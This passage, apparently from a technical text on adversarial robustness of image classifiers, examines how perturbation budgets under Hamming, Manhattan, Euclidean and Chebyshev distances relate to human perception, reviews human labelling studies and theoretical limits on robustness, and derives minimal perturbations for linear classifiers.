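| Correct on the distorted set | 3% | 57% | 36% |
| Average confidence, originals | 4.47 | 4.31 | 4.45 |
| Average confidence, distorted set | 4.19 | 2.97 | 3.04 |

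The three groups add up to 399 people, although the abstract gives a total of 299.

The clearest case is the digits, where the hand edits changed slightly fewer pixels than the attack did. People almost always gave the attacked digits their original labels, but almost never did so for the edited ones. No limit on the number of changed pixels could have allowed the attacked digits while excluding the edited ones.

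People were also nearly as confident about the edited digits as about the originals, so they evidently saw a different digit. Confidence fell much further on the distorted CIFAR-10 pictures, which suggests that many had become hard to recognise without turning into anything else. The accuracy figures combine these two outcomes, although a classifier should give the new label when people see something different, and no label is right when the picture has only become hard to recognise.

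The Euclidean and Chebyshev budgets in these studies are large. The Euclidean budget of 6 is twelve times the usual 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and Sharif and colleagues chose it by trial because they found no accepted limit in the literature. Their Chebyshev budget of 0.1 is about three times 8/255. They concede that people might still give the images their original labels at lower budgets, but warn that attacks might then fail to find adversarial examples. That worry is unfounded for ordinary networks, since Redgrave and Czajka's conventionally trained bird classifier failed almost completely at 1/255, but it may hold for networks trained to resist attacks.

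### Small shifts at large distances

These distances can also be large between images that plainly show the same object, even without an attack. Sharif and colleagues compare pictures with slightly shifted or rotated copies and find that at least 3,010 of the 3,072 channel values differ. The Euclidean distance is at least 15.8, more than 30 times the usual budget, and the Chebyshev distance is at least 0.87, almost 28 times the usual budget.

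It is also more than twice the Euclidean distance at which participants misread 43% of the distorted pictures. A tester who raised the budget enough to include these shifts would therefore also include many pictures that people no longer recognise.

The distances are so large because all four compare each pixel with the one at the same position in the other picture. Take a 32-by-32 RGB picture, with channel values from 0 to 1, whose left half is black and right half is white. Moving the boundary one pixel to the left turns a column of 32 pixels from black to white, which gives a Manhattan distance of 96, a Euclidean distance of 9.8 and a Chebyshev distance of 1. If the picture has alternating black and white columns, the same shift changes every pixel and the Euclidean distance is 55.4, the largest possible. If the picture is uniformly grey, the distance is zero. The distance produced by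 a harmless shift depends almost entirely on the picture, so a tester can only sensibly limit shifts in pixels and rotations in degrees.

### Classifiers that are too stable

If a budget is large enough for the true class to change, a classifier that gives the same label to every image within it mislabels some of them. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) shows how easily this happens with digits. Suppose a program sets every pixel value above 0.5 to 1 and every other value to 0 before a network classifies the digit. If the original digit is purely black and white, changing each pixel by less than 0.5 cannot affect the network's output, so the classifier withstands every Chebyshev budget below 0.5.

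If some background pixels around a white 1 on a black background are raised to 0.49, the resulting grey strokes can make people see a 4. The program erases those strokes, so the network still classifies the image as a 1. An ordinary robustness test would count this as a success because it compares the network's answer with the original image's label.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues measured how often changes that alter what an image shows fit within published perturbation budgets. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, but overly stable classifiers still label it a 3.

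To find these images automatically, a program takes a digit and looks for the closest training image of another class, after trying small rotations, shifts and changes of size. Under a Hamming limit, it then groups the differing pixels into clusters and copies over only the clusters needed to change the digit. Under a Chebyshev limit, it moves every pixel's value as far towards the other image as the limit allows. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

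Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a label that differed from the original label.

| Change | Automatic search | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Hamming, 25.9 pixels on average | 55% | not reported |
| Chebyshev 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| Chebyshev 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Two of the automatic figures may be somewhat too high. In their earlier account of what appears to be the same experiment, Jacobsen and colleagues give 48% for Hamming and 14% for Chebyshev 0.3 at the 70% threshold. The figures of 55% and 21% probably also include images for which the new label was only the most common answer.

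Contrast can explain the jump in the hand-made results between 0.3 and 0.4. With a budget of 0.4, an attacker can fade an old stroke from 1 to 0.6 and draw a new one at 0.4, so the two differ by only 0.2. With a budget of 0.3 the difference is 0.4, and with the budget of 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used it is 0.5, which helps explain why their digits stayed readable. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every digit into the same uniform grey square.

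### A valid certificate for the wrong label

Tramèr and colleagues also tested a published classifier certified on 87% of the MNIST test images for changes up to a Chebyshev distance of 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, its answers matched people's labels 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits.

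People had relabelled 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the hand-made ones. A classifier that never changed its answer would therefore agree with them on about 63% and 12%, which are the observed figures. The proof behind the certificate is correct, but it guarantees only that the classifier's label stays the same, even if the image now shows something else.

It is harder to say whether robust classifiers are worse in this respect than ordinary ones. On the altered digits that people relabelled, Tramèr and colleagues found that an ordinary network agreed with people more often than any of the five robust classifiers. For the Hamming changes, it agreed on 80%, against 27% to 58% for the robust classifiers. But the ordinary network in Jacobsen and colleagues' version agreed on only 54%, slightly less often than two of the robust classifiers did. The comparison therefore depends on which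 ordinary network is used.

Better evidence comes from networks that differ only in the budget used in training. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks with Chebyshev budgets from 0 to 0.4 and found that the networks agreed with people less as the budget rose. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 were more likely to miss a real change of digit than the one trained with a budget of 0.

Ordinary test images don't expose the problem, because MNIST digits are centred, upright, nearly black-and-white and rarely ambiguous between two digits, so a network can score well using cues that have little to do with a digit's shape. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good sign of an 8 in this collection, and changes of up to 0.4 in pixel brightness hardly affect that number. Training on rotated and shifted digits weakened these cues and raised agreement with people,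 but networks trained for large budgets still did worse than the ordinary network.

### Why a better distance can't fully solve this

Suppose some harmless change to an image is larger than $\varepsilon^*$, the distance from that image to the nearest image of another class. Then any perturbation budget allows one of two errors. A budget below $\varepsilon^*$ excludes the harmless change, so the classifier may still fail on it. With a budget above $\varepsilon^*$, a classifier that keeps its label for every image within the budget misclassifies the nearest image of the other class.

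Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 19, and so does adding random noise that they describe as imperceptible. A similar replacement is possible in any picture with a small object, because the object covers few pixels. However, 19 is a large distance. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a Chebyshev limit of 4/255 allows a Euclidean distance of at most about 6.1.

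A distance would avoid the conflict if it always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. But with such a distance, one could classify every image perfectly by keeping one labelled image of each class and giving each new image the label of the nearest one. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification problem.

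The proof concerns distances between arbitrary pictures and doesn't rule out a reliable budget for very small changes. If every image of another class is at least a certain distance from the original, any budget below that distance is safe, even if it excludes many harmless changes. The practical difficulty is finding how small the budget must be.

### What people see at 8/255

Results for digits at 0.3 or 0.4 are weak evidence about colour pictures at 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied this smaller budget directly in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that reached 73.71% robust accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The classifier failed on the other 2,629 of the 10,000 test images.

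Three members of the team and GPT-4, an AI model from OpenAI, labelled the attacked versions of these images and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions. The researchers called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 28% of the failures and 7% of the whole test set.

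For 39% of the invalid images, the classifier and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive, because they seem to clearly show a different object. The others are ambiguous and show nothing recognisable. So even within the usual budget, the original label is no longer right for some images.

The 7% figure is less certain than the existence of such images. All three labellers belonged to the research team and knew the purpose of the study. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and people misread some of them even without an attack. On average, the three labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and their accuracy was 25% higher on the originals. If that means 25 percentage points, they misread about 300 of the 2,629 originals. They also saw the attacked versions first, which may have helped them with the originals.

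The selection of images matters too. The classifier's accuracy without an attack was 93.68%, so it would have mislabelled about 630 of the 2,629 images anyway, and some of these may be hard for people as well. The 7,371 images that the classifier labelled correctly could have other altered versions, within the same budget, that would mislead people, but nobody searched for them.

Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks misled people more often than attacks on ordinary networks did. Faint noise doesn't change a robust network's output, so an attack has to make the image resemble another object. As classifiers improve, a larger share of their remaining errors may be on images that people also misread.

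Bartoldson and colleagues estimate human accuracy on the full test at 90.46%, assuming that people would label the other 7,371 attacked images correctly. This is an argument against treating 100% as the goal, and it is consistent with their separate forecast that classifiers would reach about 90% with more computing power.

They propose removing the invalid images from the test, which raises their classifier's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. But they looked for invalid images only among those that this classifier had got wrong, so removing them could not have lowered its score. A different classifier might have classified some of the 727 removed images correctly, and would then gain less from their removal. A fair comparison would need people to check attacks on every classifier under test.

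### Distances that allow for movement or content

The *Wasserstein distance* measures how much brightness has to move, and how far, to turn one picture into the other. Each amount of brightness is multiplied by the distance it moves, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible total. If a white dot moves by one pixel, the Wasserstein distance is 1, and if it moves by ten pixels, the distance is 10. The Manhattan distance is 2 in both cases, because one pixel turns black and another turns white.

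Wasserstein distance multiplies the amount of brightness moved by how far it moves, so a small shift gives a smaller distance than a large one. But a harmless change and a harmful one can still be the same distance from the original. Suppose a digit has a total brightness of 100. Shifting it by one pixel gives a distance of 100. Turning a 3 into a 5 might remove one unit of brightness from each of ten pixels and add one unit to each of ten others. If that brightness moves ten pixels on average, the distance is also 100. The basic definition also requires both images to have the same total brightness, so comparing a photograph with a brightened copy needs an extra rule.

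Learned measures such as LPIPS can tolerate small movements, but an attacker can look for changes that the underlying network barely responds to. A formula such as SSIM can give a low similarity score to images that show the same thing and a high score to images that don't. Sharif and colleagues report an SSIM of only 0.36 for a picture and its slightly moved copy, but 0.95 for two portraits after they swapped the faces of two actors.

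### Setting a budget from the distances between classes

A budget should be well below the distance to the nearest picture that shows something else. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, turned this into a rule. For each of the $m$ training images $x_i$ with label $y_i$, they find the Euclidean distance to the nearest training image of the other class, and then take the average:

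$$\kappa = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\;\min_{j:\,y_j\neq y_i}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert_2.$$

They set the budget at $\kappa/10$, assuming that a perturbation one tenth the size of the typical gap between classes does not change the image's class.

For the digits 4 and 5, $\kappa$ was 0.72, and for CIFAR-10 aeroplanes and cars, 0.39. The budgets are therefore 0.072 and 0.039. These look small because Fawzi and colleagues first rescaled every image to a Euclidean length of 1. A CIFAR-10 image whose values have a root mean square of 0.5 has a length of 27.7, so a budget of 0.039 corresponds to about 1.1 on the usual scale, roughly twice the common budget of 0.5.

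Nothing in the rule justifies dividing by ten in particular, and the choice affects which classifiers pass. Fawzi and colleagues call a linear digit classifier highly non-robust because the average change needed to fool it was 0.08. But this is slightly above the budget of 0.072, so the classifier passes under the strict rule.

The average also doesn't show which images are unusually close to another class, and the nearest training image from that class may be much farther away than the nearest possible one. Jacobsen and colleagues found that copying only the necessary clusters of pixels from the nearest digit took roughly half as many changes as copying the whole digit.

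The rule also does not determine which distance to use. Fawzi and colleagues give an example of simple drawings of a basketball, a football and an umbrella, where any two pictures differ by less than 0.11 in every channel value. A Chebyshev budget of 0.11 therefore allows one object to be changed into another, while a Euclidean ball of the same volume does not. For digits, which are almost black-and-white, they think the Chebyshev distance is probably the better choice.

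A more cautious procedure starts from the same measurements and then checks them with people:

1. Choose the distance that fits the threat, and measure every image at the size and on the scale at which the attacker changes it.
2. For each image, find the nearest image with a different label in the whole collection, including versions with small shifts and rotations. Look at the closest pairs, because a wrong label can make a distance far too small.
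3. Sort the distances by pair of classes and use the low end, such as the value below which 1% of them fall, instead of the average.
4. Take half of that value as an upper limit for the budget.
5. Ask someone to change the class of about 50 images by hand within this limit, and attack the most robust classifier available. Show the results, mixed with unaltered images, to people who don't know which are which, and let them answer "nothing recognisable".
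6. Lower the budget until people give a new label to altered images hardly more often than to unaltered ones, and publish both rates.

Step 4 halves the distance because of the triangle inequality. If two images of different classes are a distance $d$ apart, no image can be closer than $d/2$ to both. A classifier can therefore assign each original's label to every image within a radius smaller than $d/2$ around it. With a radius larger than $d/2$, some images may fall within range of both originals, and no classifier can give them both labels.

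The limit prevents contradictions between known images, but it doesn't guarantee that people see the same thing throughout each ball. Two different digits nearly always have some pixel that is white in one and black in the other, so their Chebyshev distance is close to 1, and half that distance is about 0.5. Even at 0.4, people relabelled 88% of the hand-altered digits. A tenth of the distance, as Fawzi and colleagues propose, is about 0.1. That is much more plausible, but only tests with people can show whether it is low enough.

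A single budget may also be too loose for some classes and too strict for others. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some digits were easier to turn into each other than others, and when they altered a 1, they used only a 7 or a 4 as the target. Separate budgets for each class would account for this, as long as the tester also reports accuracy for each class.

The same check casts doubt on large Hamming budgets for digits. The attack by Papernot and colleagues changed about 32 pixels on average, and people could still read the altered digits. But a budget of 32 pixels also allows the edits by Tramèr and colleagues, which turned one digit into another by changing about 26 pixels on average.

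## How large a budget any classifier can withstand

Some budgets are too large for any classifier to withstand. Every classifier creates boundaries between classes, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, most of the images in a class lie close to a boundary. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, used this fact to prove limits on the budget that any classifier can withstand, whether it is a neural network or a person.

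Their theorem concerns images of $n$ by $n$ pixels with $h$ channel values per pixel, stored with a fixed number of bits. It applies to any class that contains at most half of all the images that such files can hold, and at most one class can be larger than that. In each class it covers, more than a share $1-r$ of the images can change class if an attacker may alter up to

$$k = 2 + n\sqrt{\frac{h}{2}\ln\frac{2}{r}}$$

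channel values. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and 99% of a class ($r$ = 0.01), $k$ is about 634 out of 150,528 values, or 0.4%. A version that counts pixels leaves out the factor $\sqrt{h}$ and gives about 367 of the 50,176 pixels. The limit grows with $n$, while the number of values grows with $n^2$, so the share shrinks as images get larger. At 1,000 by 1,000 pixels it is below 0.1%.

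The Manhattan limit is also 634, because no channel value can change by more than 1. The Manhattan distance between two images with random values is about 50,400.

### Why a few hundred changes are enough

The proof treats each possible image as a point in a network, called a Hamming graph, and joins two points if their images differ in exactly one channel value. The fewest steps between two points is the Hamming distance between their images, counted in channel values. For black-and-white images of four pixels, the graph has 16 points, and each has four neighbours.

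Let $S$ be the set of images in a class that stay in the class after any $k$ or fewer changes. Every image within $k$ steps of $S$ is then also in the class, so $S$ and these images together fill at most half of the graph. We want to know how small $S$ must be for this to hold.

Dai and Gifford answer this question with L. H. Harper's theorem on how slowly a set in a Hamming graph can grow. Let $N = n^2h$ be the number of channel values, and let $X$ be the number of heads in $N$ tosses of a coin, with the coin's bias chosen to make growth as slow as possible. If $S$ contains a fraction $P(X \le m)$ of the graph's points, then the set of points within $k$ steps of $S$ contains at least a fraction $P(X \le m + k)$.

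The number of heads rarely differs from its average by more than a few times $\sqrt{N}$. If the second probability is at most one half and $k = 2 + c\sqrt{N}$, Hoeffding's inequality shows that $S$ makes up less than $2e^{-2c^2}$ of the class. Since $\sqrt{N} = n\sqrt{h}$, the number of changes needed is of order $n$.

For example, take the class of 10 by 10 black-and-white images with at most 49 white pixels, which contains 46% of all such images. An image stays in the class after any 10 pixel changes only if it has at most 39 white pixels, and only 1.8% of all images do. Changing 10 pixels can therefore move 96% of the class out of it. The general formula guarantees only 44% here, because it has to hold for every class and its bound is not tight.

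A limit on the Hamming distance also limits the other distances. Each changed value contributes at most 1 to the sum of $\lvert\delta_i\rvert^p$, so $k$ changes have a p-norm of at most $k^{1/p}$. For $k$ = 634, this bound is 634 for $p$ = 1, 25.2 for $p$ = 2 and 5.0 for $p$ = 4.

### A classifier that comes close to the limit

Dai and Gifford show that no proof could bring the limit far below 634. Their example is a classifier that adds up all the channel values and labels an image "dark" if the total is less than half the maximum, and "bright" otherwise.

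Each changed value moves the total by at most 1, so an image whose total is 200 below the threshold withstands 200 changes. For random 8-bit images of 224 by 224 pixels, the total has a standard deviation of about 112. Half of the dark images are more than 76 below the threshold, and 1% are more than 290 below it. A limit that holds for every classifier and for 99% of a class must therefore be at least about 290, so 634 is at most about 2.2 times too high. Dai and Gifford's own formula guarantees only 94 for this classifier, because it uses a cruder estimate of the same tail.

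### Bit depth and the Euclidean distance

For the Euclidean distance, 25.2 is too high. Suppose an attacker wants to raise the total brightness of an image by 290. Turning 290 black values white changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 17. Raising about 74,000 values by one level each adds the same total brightness but changes the image by a distance of only 1.07. The second method requires fine brightness levels, so finer levels help the attacker.

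Dai and Gifford prove a second limit that takes this into account. They divide the cube of all images with values between 0 and 1 into small cells, one for each image that a file with $b$ bits per value can hold. Starting from a stored image, they jump to a random point in its cell, move from there to the nearest point that belongs to another class, and jump to the stored image of that point's cell. Each jump costs at most the diameter of a cell, $n\sqrt{h}/2^b$, and the move in between costs at most $\sqrt{2\ln(2/r)}$ for all but a share $r$ of the class. The total is

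$$\sqrt{2\ln\frac{2}{r}} + \frac{2n\sqrt{h}}{2^b}.$$

For 8-bit images of 224 by 224 pixels and 99% of a class, the limit is 3.26 + 3.03, or about 6.3, while two random images are about 159 apart. The limit is 15.4 at 6 bits and 3.3 at 16 bits. As the number of bits grows, the second term approaches zero, so the limit depends less and less on the size of the image.

Increasing the bit depth reduces the robustness that classifiers can achieve, rather than only tightening the proven limit on it. On one-bit images of this size, the brightness classifier withstands about 500 changes on 1% of its dark images, a Euclidean distance of about 22. On 16-bit images, no classifier can withstand a distance of 3.3 on that share of a class.

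For higher values of $p$, the limit is the same expression raised to the power $2/p$. This limit approaches 1 as $p$ grows, so for the Chebyshev distance the theorem implies only that an attacker who can set every value freely can change the label.

### The limits beside the budgets in use

Shafahi and colleagues proved a related inequality for images whose values can be any number from 0 to 1. It is sharper for the Euclidean distance because it doesn't have to allow for rounding. Suppose a class fills half of the cube and all its images count equally. The share that cannot leave within a Euclidean distance ε is then at most

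$$2\left(1 - \Phi(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. For Manhattan distance, ε is first divided by $\sqrt{N}$. For Chebyshev distance, the Euclidean formula applies unchanged, since a change is never larger by Chebyshev than by Euclidean distance. Smaller classes are more fragile still.

The table applies both results to the usual CIFAR-10 budgets.

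| Budget | Dai and Gifford: 99% of a class can leave at | Dai and Gifford: no guarantee below | Shafahi and colleagues: share that can leave at the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan 12 | 92 | 35 | at least 41% |
| Euclidean 0.5 | 3.7 | 1.6 | at least 79% |
| Chebyshev 8/255 | 1 | 1 | at least 6% |

Dai and Gifford's limits don't rule out robustness at any of these budgets. Hamming distance has no standard budget, but the attack by Papernot and colleagues changed about 32 pixels, and Dai and Gifford's formula implies that altering that many can change the classification of about 80% of the digit-sized images in a class.

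The sharper inequality does limit robustness at the Euclidean budget of 0.5. If all images counted equally, no classifier could keep more than 21% of such a class safe. Yet the best training method mentioned earlier scored 84.97% at this budget on real CIFAR-10 pictures. Robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the share of pictures that are safe, but a gap this wide suggests that real pictures aren't spread evenly through the cube.

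The Chebyshev figure has to be low. Suppose a classifier labels each image only by whether the red value of its top left pixel is above or below the middle of the range. A change of 8 levels can flip the label only if that value is one of the 16 closest to the middle, out of 256. The classifier is useless, but it withstands a budget of 8/255 on 94% of all images, which is almost exactly what the inequality allows. Any stronger statement about Chebyshev budgets has to use more specific properties of the classes.

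One such fact is the number of classes. Shafahi and colleagues point out that ImageNet has 1,000, so at least one must fill no more than a thousandth of the cube. Their inequality then implies that at least 12% of the images in that class can be moved out of it with a budget of 4/255, again counting all images equally.

### Most of the counted images are noise

There are $256^{150528}$ possible 8-bit colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, a number with 362,508 digits. Nearly all of them look like static. Dai and Gifford use this to justify leaving out any class that contains more than half of the possible images, since such a class must include a great deal of noise. But the remaining classes can also consist mostly of noise, and the theorem gives each noisy image the same weight as a photograph. If a class contains a tenth of the possible images, the 1% of it that may be robust could still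 include every photograph ever taken.

The theorem can hold for a class that contains no static, even if its photographs withstand small changes. Suppose a class consists of every image within a Euclidean distance of 10 of one photograph. In 150,528 dimensions, 99% of the volume of this ball lies within 0.0003 of its surface, if we ignore the box constraint and rounding. Nearly every image in the class can therefore be moved out of it by a tiny change, but no change smaller than 10 can move the photograph at the centre out.

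So the title of the 2021 paper overstates its theorem. The 2023 conference version has the same main result but a more careful title, *Fundamental limits on the robustness of image classifiers*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a similar theorem about points on a sphere as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robustness on real images is impossible.

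### Line drawings as small changes

The theorem applies to every classifier, including a person. Dai and Gifford imagine someone in a room who sees images on a monitor and gives each one a label or none. A program stores the answers so that the same image always gets the same response. If the person leaves at least half of all possible images unlabelled because they look like static, the theorem implies that most of the labelled images can lose their label after a change to a few hundred values.

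Dai and Gifford connect this to line drawings. They lay a thin drawing of a parachute over a photograph and over random noise, and the parachute is easy to see in both, though the drawing changes few pixels. A black line 200 pixels long and one pixel wide on a white background of 224 by 224 pixels has a Manhattan distance of 600, just inside the limit of 634. Its Euclidean distance is 24.5, about four times the limit of 6.3. They accept that line drawings can be large by Euclidean distance, and they don't settle which small Euclidean changes could be meaningful to people.

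The drawings are a good example of a small change that matters, but the theorem doesn't predict them. The theorem shows that most labelled images can lose their label, whereas the parachute gives a label to an image that had none. Unlabelled images fill at least half the space in this thought experiment, and the theorem covers them only if they fill exactly half. The labelled images also include barely recognisable ones, so the theorem doesn't imply that changing a few hundred values can make a clear photograph of a horse meaningless.

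Dai and Gifford's practical conclusion still holds despite these objections. A vision system whose labels match people's should change its label when someone draws a parachute, however few pixels the lines cover. The hand-edited digits that real participants relabelled support the same conclusion.

### Limits that assume something about the pictures

To say something about photographs, a theorem has to assume how they are distributed. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018), suppose that a program generates each picture from $d$ random numbers, drawn from a normal distribution. They also assume that the program is smooth, so that moving the random numbers by a distance $t$ changes the picture by at most $Lt$ for some constant $L$. If no class contains more than half of the pictures, the share that can change class within a distance η is at least

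$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}.$$

At η = $2L$ this is 83%. After rescaling, a typical picture has length about $\sqrt{d}$, so the change is small compared with the picture when there are many random numbers and $L$ is small.

For a generator that makes CIFAR-10 pictures from 100 random numbers, changing a picture by 10% of the typical Euclidean length is enough to change the class of at least a quarter of the pictures, whatever the classifier. If the channel values have a root mean square of 0.5, that is a distance of about 2.8, more than five times the usual budget. For photographs of house numbers, the corresponding change is 36%. Actual networks were much weaker than these limits allow. Even a network trained on attacked images could be fooled on a quarter of the generated CIFAR-10 pictures by a change of 0.2%.

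The limit therefore leaves a lot of room for better classifiers. By the same argument, if people can withstand larger changes than the formula allows, no smooth generator with many random numbers can describe real photographs. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) argues, however, that the theory doesn't apply when pictures of different classes lie on separate surfaces with no smooth path between them.

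Shafahi and colleagues assume less. They let each class have any distribution over the cube, as long as its density never exceeds a maximum $U$, where an even spread over the whole cube has a density of 1. A picture from a class to which the classifier assigns at most half the cube is then misclassified, or can leave within a Euclidean distance ε, with a probability of at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

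The printed theorem mistakenly has $2\pi$ in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) used the proof to correct this in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*.

The limit depends heavily on $U$. Neighbouring pixels in real pictures tend to be alike, so each class occupies a tiny part of the cube and its density there is enormous. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proves that a classifier can be robust on nearly all pictures only if at least one class has nearly all its pictures in a volume that shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. This concentration isn't enough by itself, because two classes could share the same small region. If the regions are also far enough apart, a robust classifier exists, though the proof doesn't provide a general way to find it.

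Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the packing on photographs of seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures. They drew a box around the pictures of each class and wrote its volume as $e^{-\lambda N}$. The smallest λ listed was 0.66, for pizza at 32 by 32 pixels, and λ rose with resolution in all three collections. With λ = 0.66, the formula by Shafahi and colleagues gives a guarantee only if the root mean square of the change is at least about 0.46, nearly half the brightness range. The attacks in the study typically needed between 0.001 and 0.01. The researchers made dozens of altered copies of each original to have enough pictures for the calculation, which may understate how varied a class is, but the gap between 0.46 and 0.01 is very wide.

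Their attacks also show that the choice of distance can reverse a conclusion. They attacked a ResNet-50, trained on attacked images of seeds, at four resolutions and recorded the mean squared change that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images. This change fell from 0.000242 at 64 by 64 pixels to 0.0000432 at 400 by 400, and they conclude that larger images are easier to attack. But the Euclidean distance rose from 1.7 to 4.6, so an attacker with a fixed Euclidean budget would find the larger images harder to attack.

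Shafahi and colleagues also doubt that the number of dimensions matters by itself. Doubling a digit's width and height by copying pixels doubles every Euclidean distance between digits, including the distance at which all classifiers must fail. Digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136 values, about as many as a CIFAR-10 picture, but the CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to fool. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 pictures, which lowers $U$.

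Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated the limits from samples of real image collections instead of assuming a distribution. According to *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), they found that the best trained classifiers were far less robust than the geometry allows, so geometry explains only a small part of why existing classifiers fail.

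| Result | Images it counts | Distances it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and Gifford | Every image a file can hold, equally | Hamming, Manhattan and Euclidean; nothing useful for Chebyshev |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Classes with a limited density in the cube | All four, but weak for Chebyshev |
| Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi | Pictures from a smooth generator | Any norm, so not Hamming; tested for Euclidean |
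| Pal and colleagues | Any distribution | Euclidean; they expect the necessary condition to extend to other p-norms |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Samples from real collections | Euclidean and Chebyshev |

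## Finding the smallest change that alters the label

To measure how far a photograph is from being mislabelled by a particular classifier, a tester has to find the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Theorems about all classifiers don't give this distance. For a linear classifier, the tester can calculate it with a formula. For a neural network, testers rely on search programs called attacks, and the distance found depends partly on how well the program searches.

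### A linear classifier, where the answer is exact

A linear classifier multiplies each channel value by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total, called the score, with a threshold. The *margin* is the gap between the score and the threshold. For example, if four channel values all equal 0.5, their weights are 4, 2, 1 and 1, and the threshold is 1.5, then the score is 4 and the margin is 2.5, so the label changes when the score falls by more than 2.5.

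How far the score can fall per unit of distance depends on the measure. Within a Chebyshev distance of 1, every input can fall by 1, which lowers the score by 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 8. Within a Manhattan distance of 1, the largest drop is 4, which comes from lowering only the input with the largest weight. Within a Euclidean distance of 1, the largest drop comes from lowering the inputs in proportion to their weights, which reduces the score by √(16 + 4 + 1 + 1), or about 4.69.

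These rates are themselves norms of the weight vector $w$. The rate for a Chebyshev budget is the Manhattan norm of the weights, the rate for a Manhattan budget is their Chebyshev norm, and the Euclidean norm pairs with itself. Mathematicians call the paired norm the *dual norm*. If the margin is $m$, the distance to the boundary is

$$\min \lVert\delta\rVert_p = \frac{m}{\lVert w\rVert_q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1.$$

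Hölder's inequality guarantees that a perturbation $\delta$ can't move the score by more than $\lVert w\rVert_q\lVert\delta\rVert_p$, so nothing smaller can use up the margin.

For the example, the formula gives a Chebyshev distance of 2.5/8 = 0.3125, a Euclidean distance of 2.5/4.69 = 0.533 and a Manhattan distance of 2.5/4 = 0.625. The Manhattan answer breaks the box constraint because it lowers the first input from 0.5 to −0.125. Within the box, the first input can fall only to 0, which reduces the score by 2. The second input must then fall by 0.25 to remove the remaining 0.5, so the true Manhattan distance is 0.75.

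The Hamming distance is 2, because changing the first input alone can lower the score by at most 2, but changing the first two inputs can lower it by 3. Without the box constraint, the Hamming distance of any image from the boundary of a linear classifier would be 1, since one input could change as much as necessary.

| Smallest by | How far each input falls | Hamming | Manhattan | Euclidean | Chebyshev |
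|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev | 0.3125, 0.3125, 0.3125, 0.3125 | 4 | 1.25 | 0.625 | **0.3125** |
| Euclidean | 0.455, 0.227, 0.114, 0.114 | 4 | 0.909 | **0.533** | 0.455 |
| Manhattan | 0.5, 0.25, 0, 0 | 2 | **0.75** | 0.559 | 0.5 |
| Hamming (one of many) | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | **2** | 1 | 0.707 | 0.5 |

The Chebyshev solution changes every input by the same amount, even those with little influence. The Euclidean solution also changes every input, but changes the influential ones more. The Manhattan solution changes only the most influential inputs.

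### Why many inputs make the Chebyshev distance tiny

Suppose a linear classifier has $n$ weights of equal size $a$, half of them positive and half negative, and the channel values vary independently from image to image with standard deviation $s$. The score then has a standard deviation of $as\sqrt{n}$. If an image's margin equals one standard deviation of the score, dividing the margin by the corresponding dual norms of the weights gives a minimum Chebyshev distance of $s/\sqrt{n}$, a minimum Euclidean distance of $s$ and a minimum Manhattan distance of $s\sqrt{n}$. The table uses $s$ = 0.25.

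| Channel values | Chebyshev | Euclidean | Manhattan | Hamming (channel values) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.0089 | 0.25 | 7.0 | at least 7 |
| 3,072 | 0.0045 | 0.25 | 13.9 | at least 14 |
| 150,528 | 0.00064 | 0.25 | 97 | at least 97 |

Shifting every value in the largest image by about a sixth of a brightness level is enough to reach the boundary. Each shift barely affects the score, but all 150,528 push it in the same direction. Goodfellow and colleagues used this kind of argument to explain why adversarial examples exist.

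Real channel values aren't independent, so the figures only illustrate the pattern. They also show that a tiny Chebyshev distance doesn't by itself mean a classifier is unusually fragile, because the same image can be a moderate distance from the boundary by another measure.

### From weights to gradients

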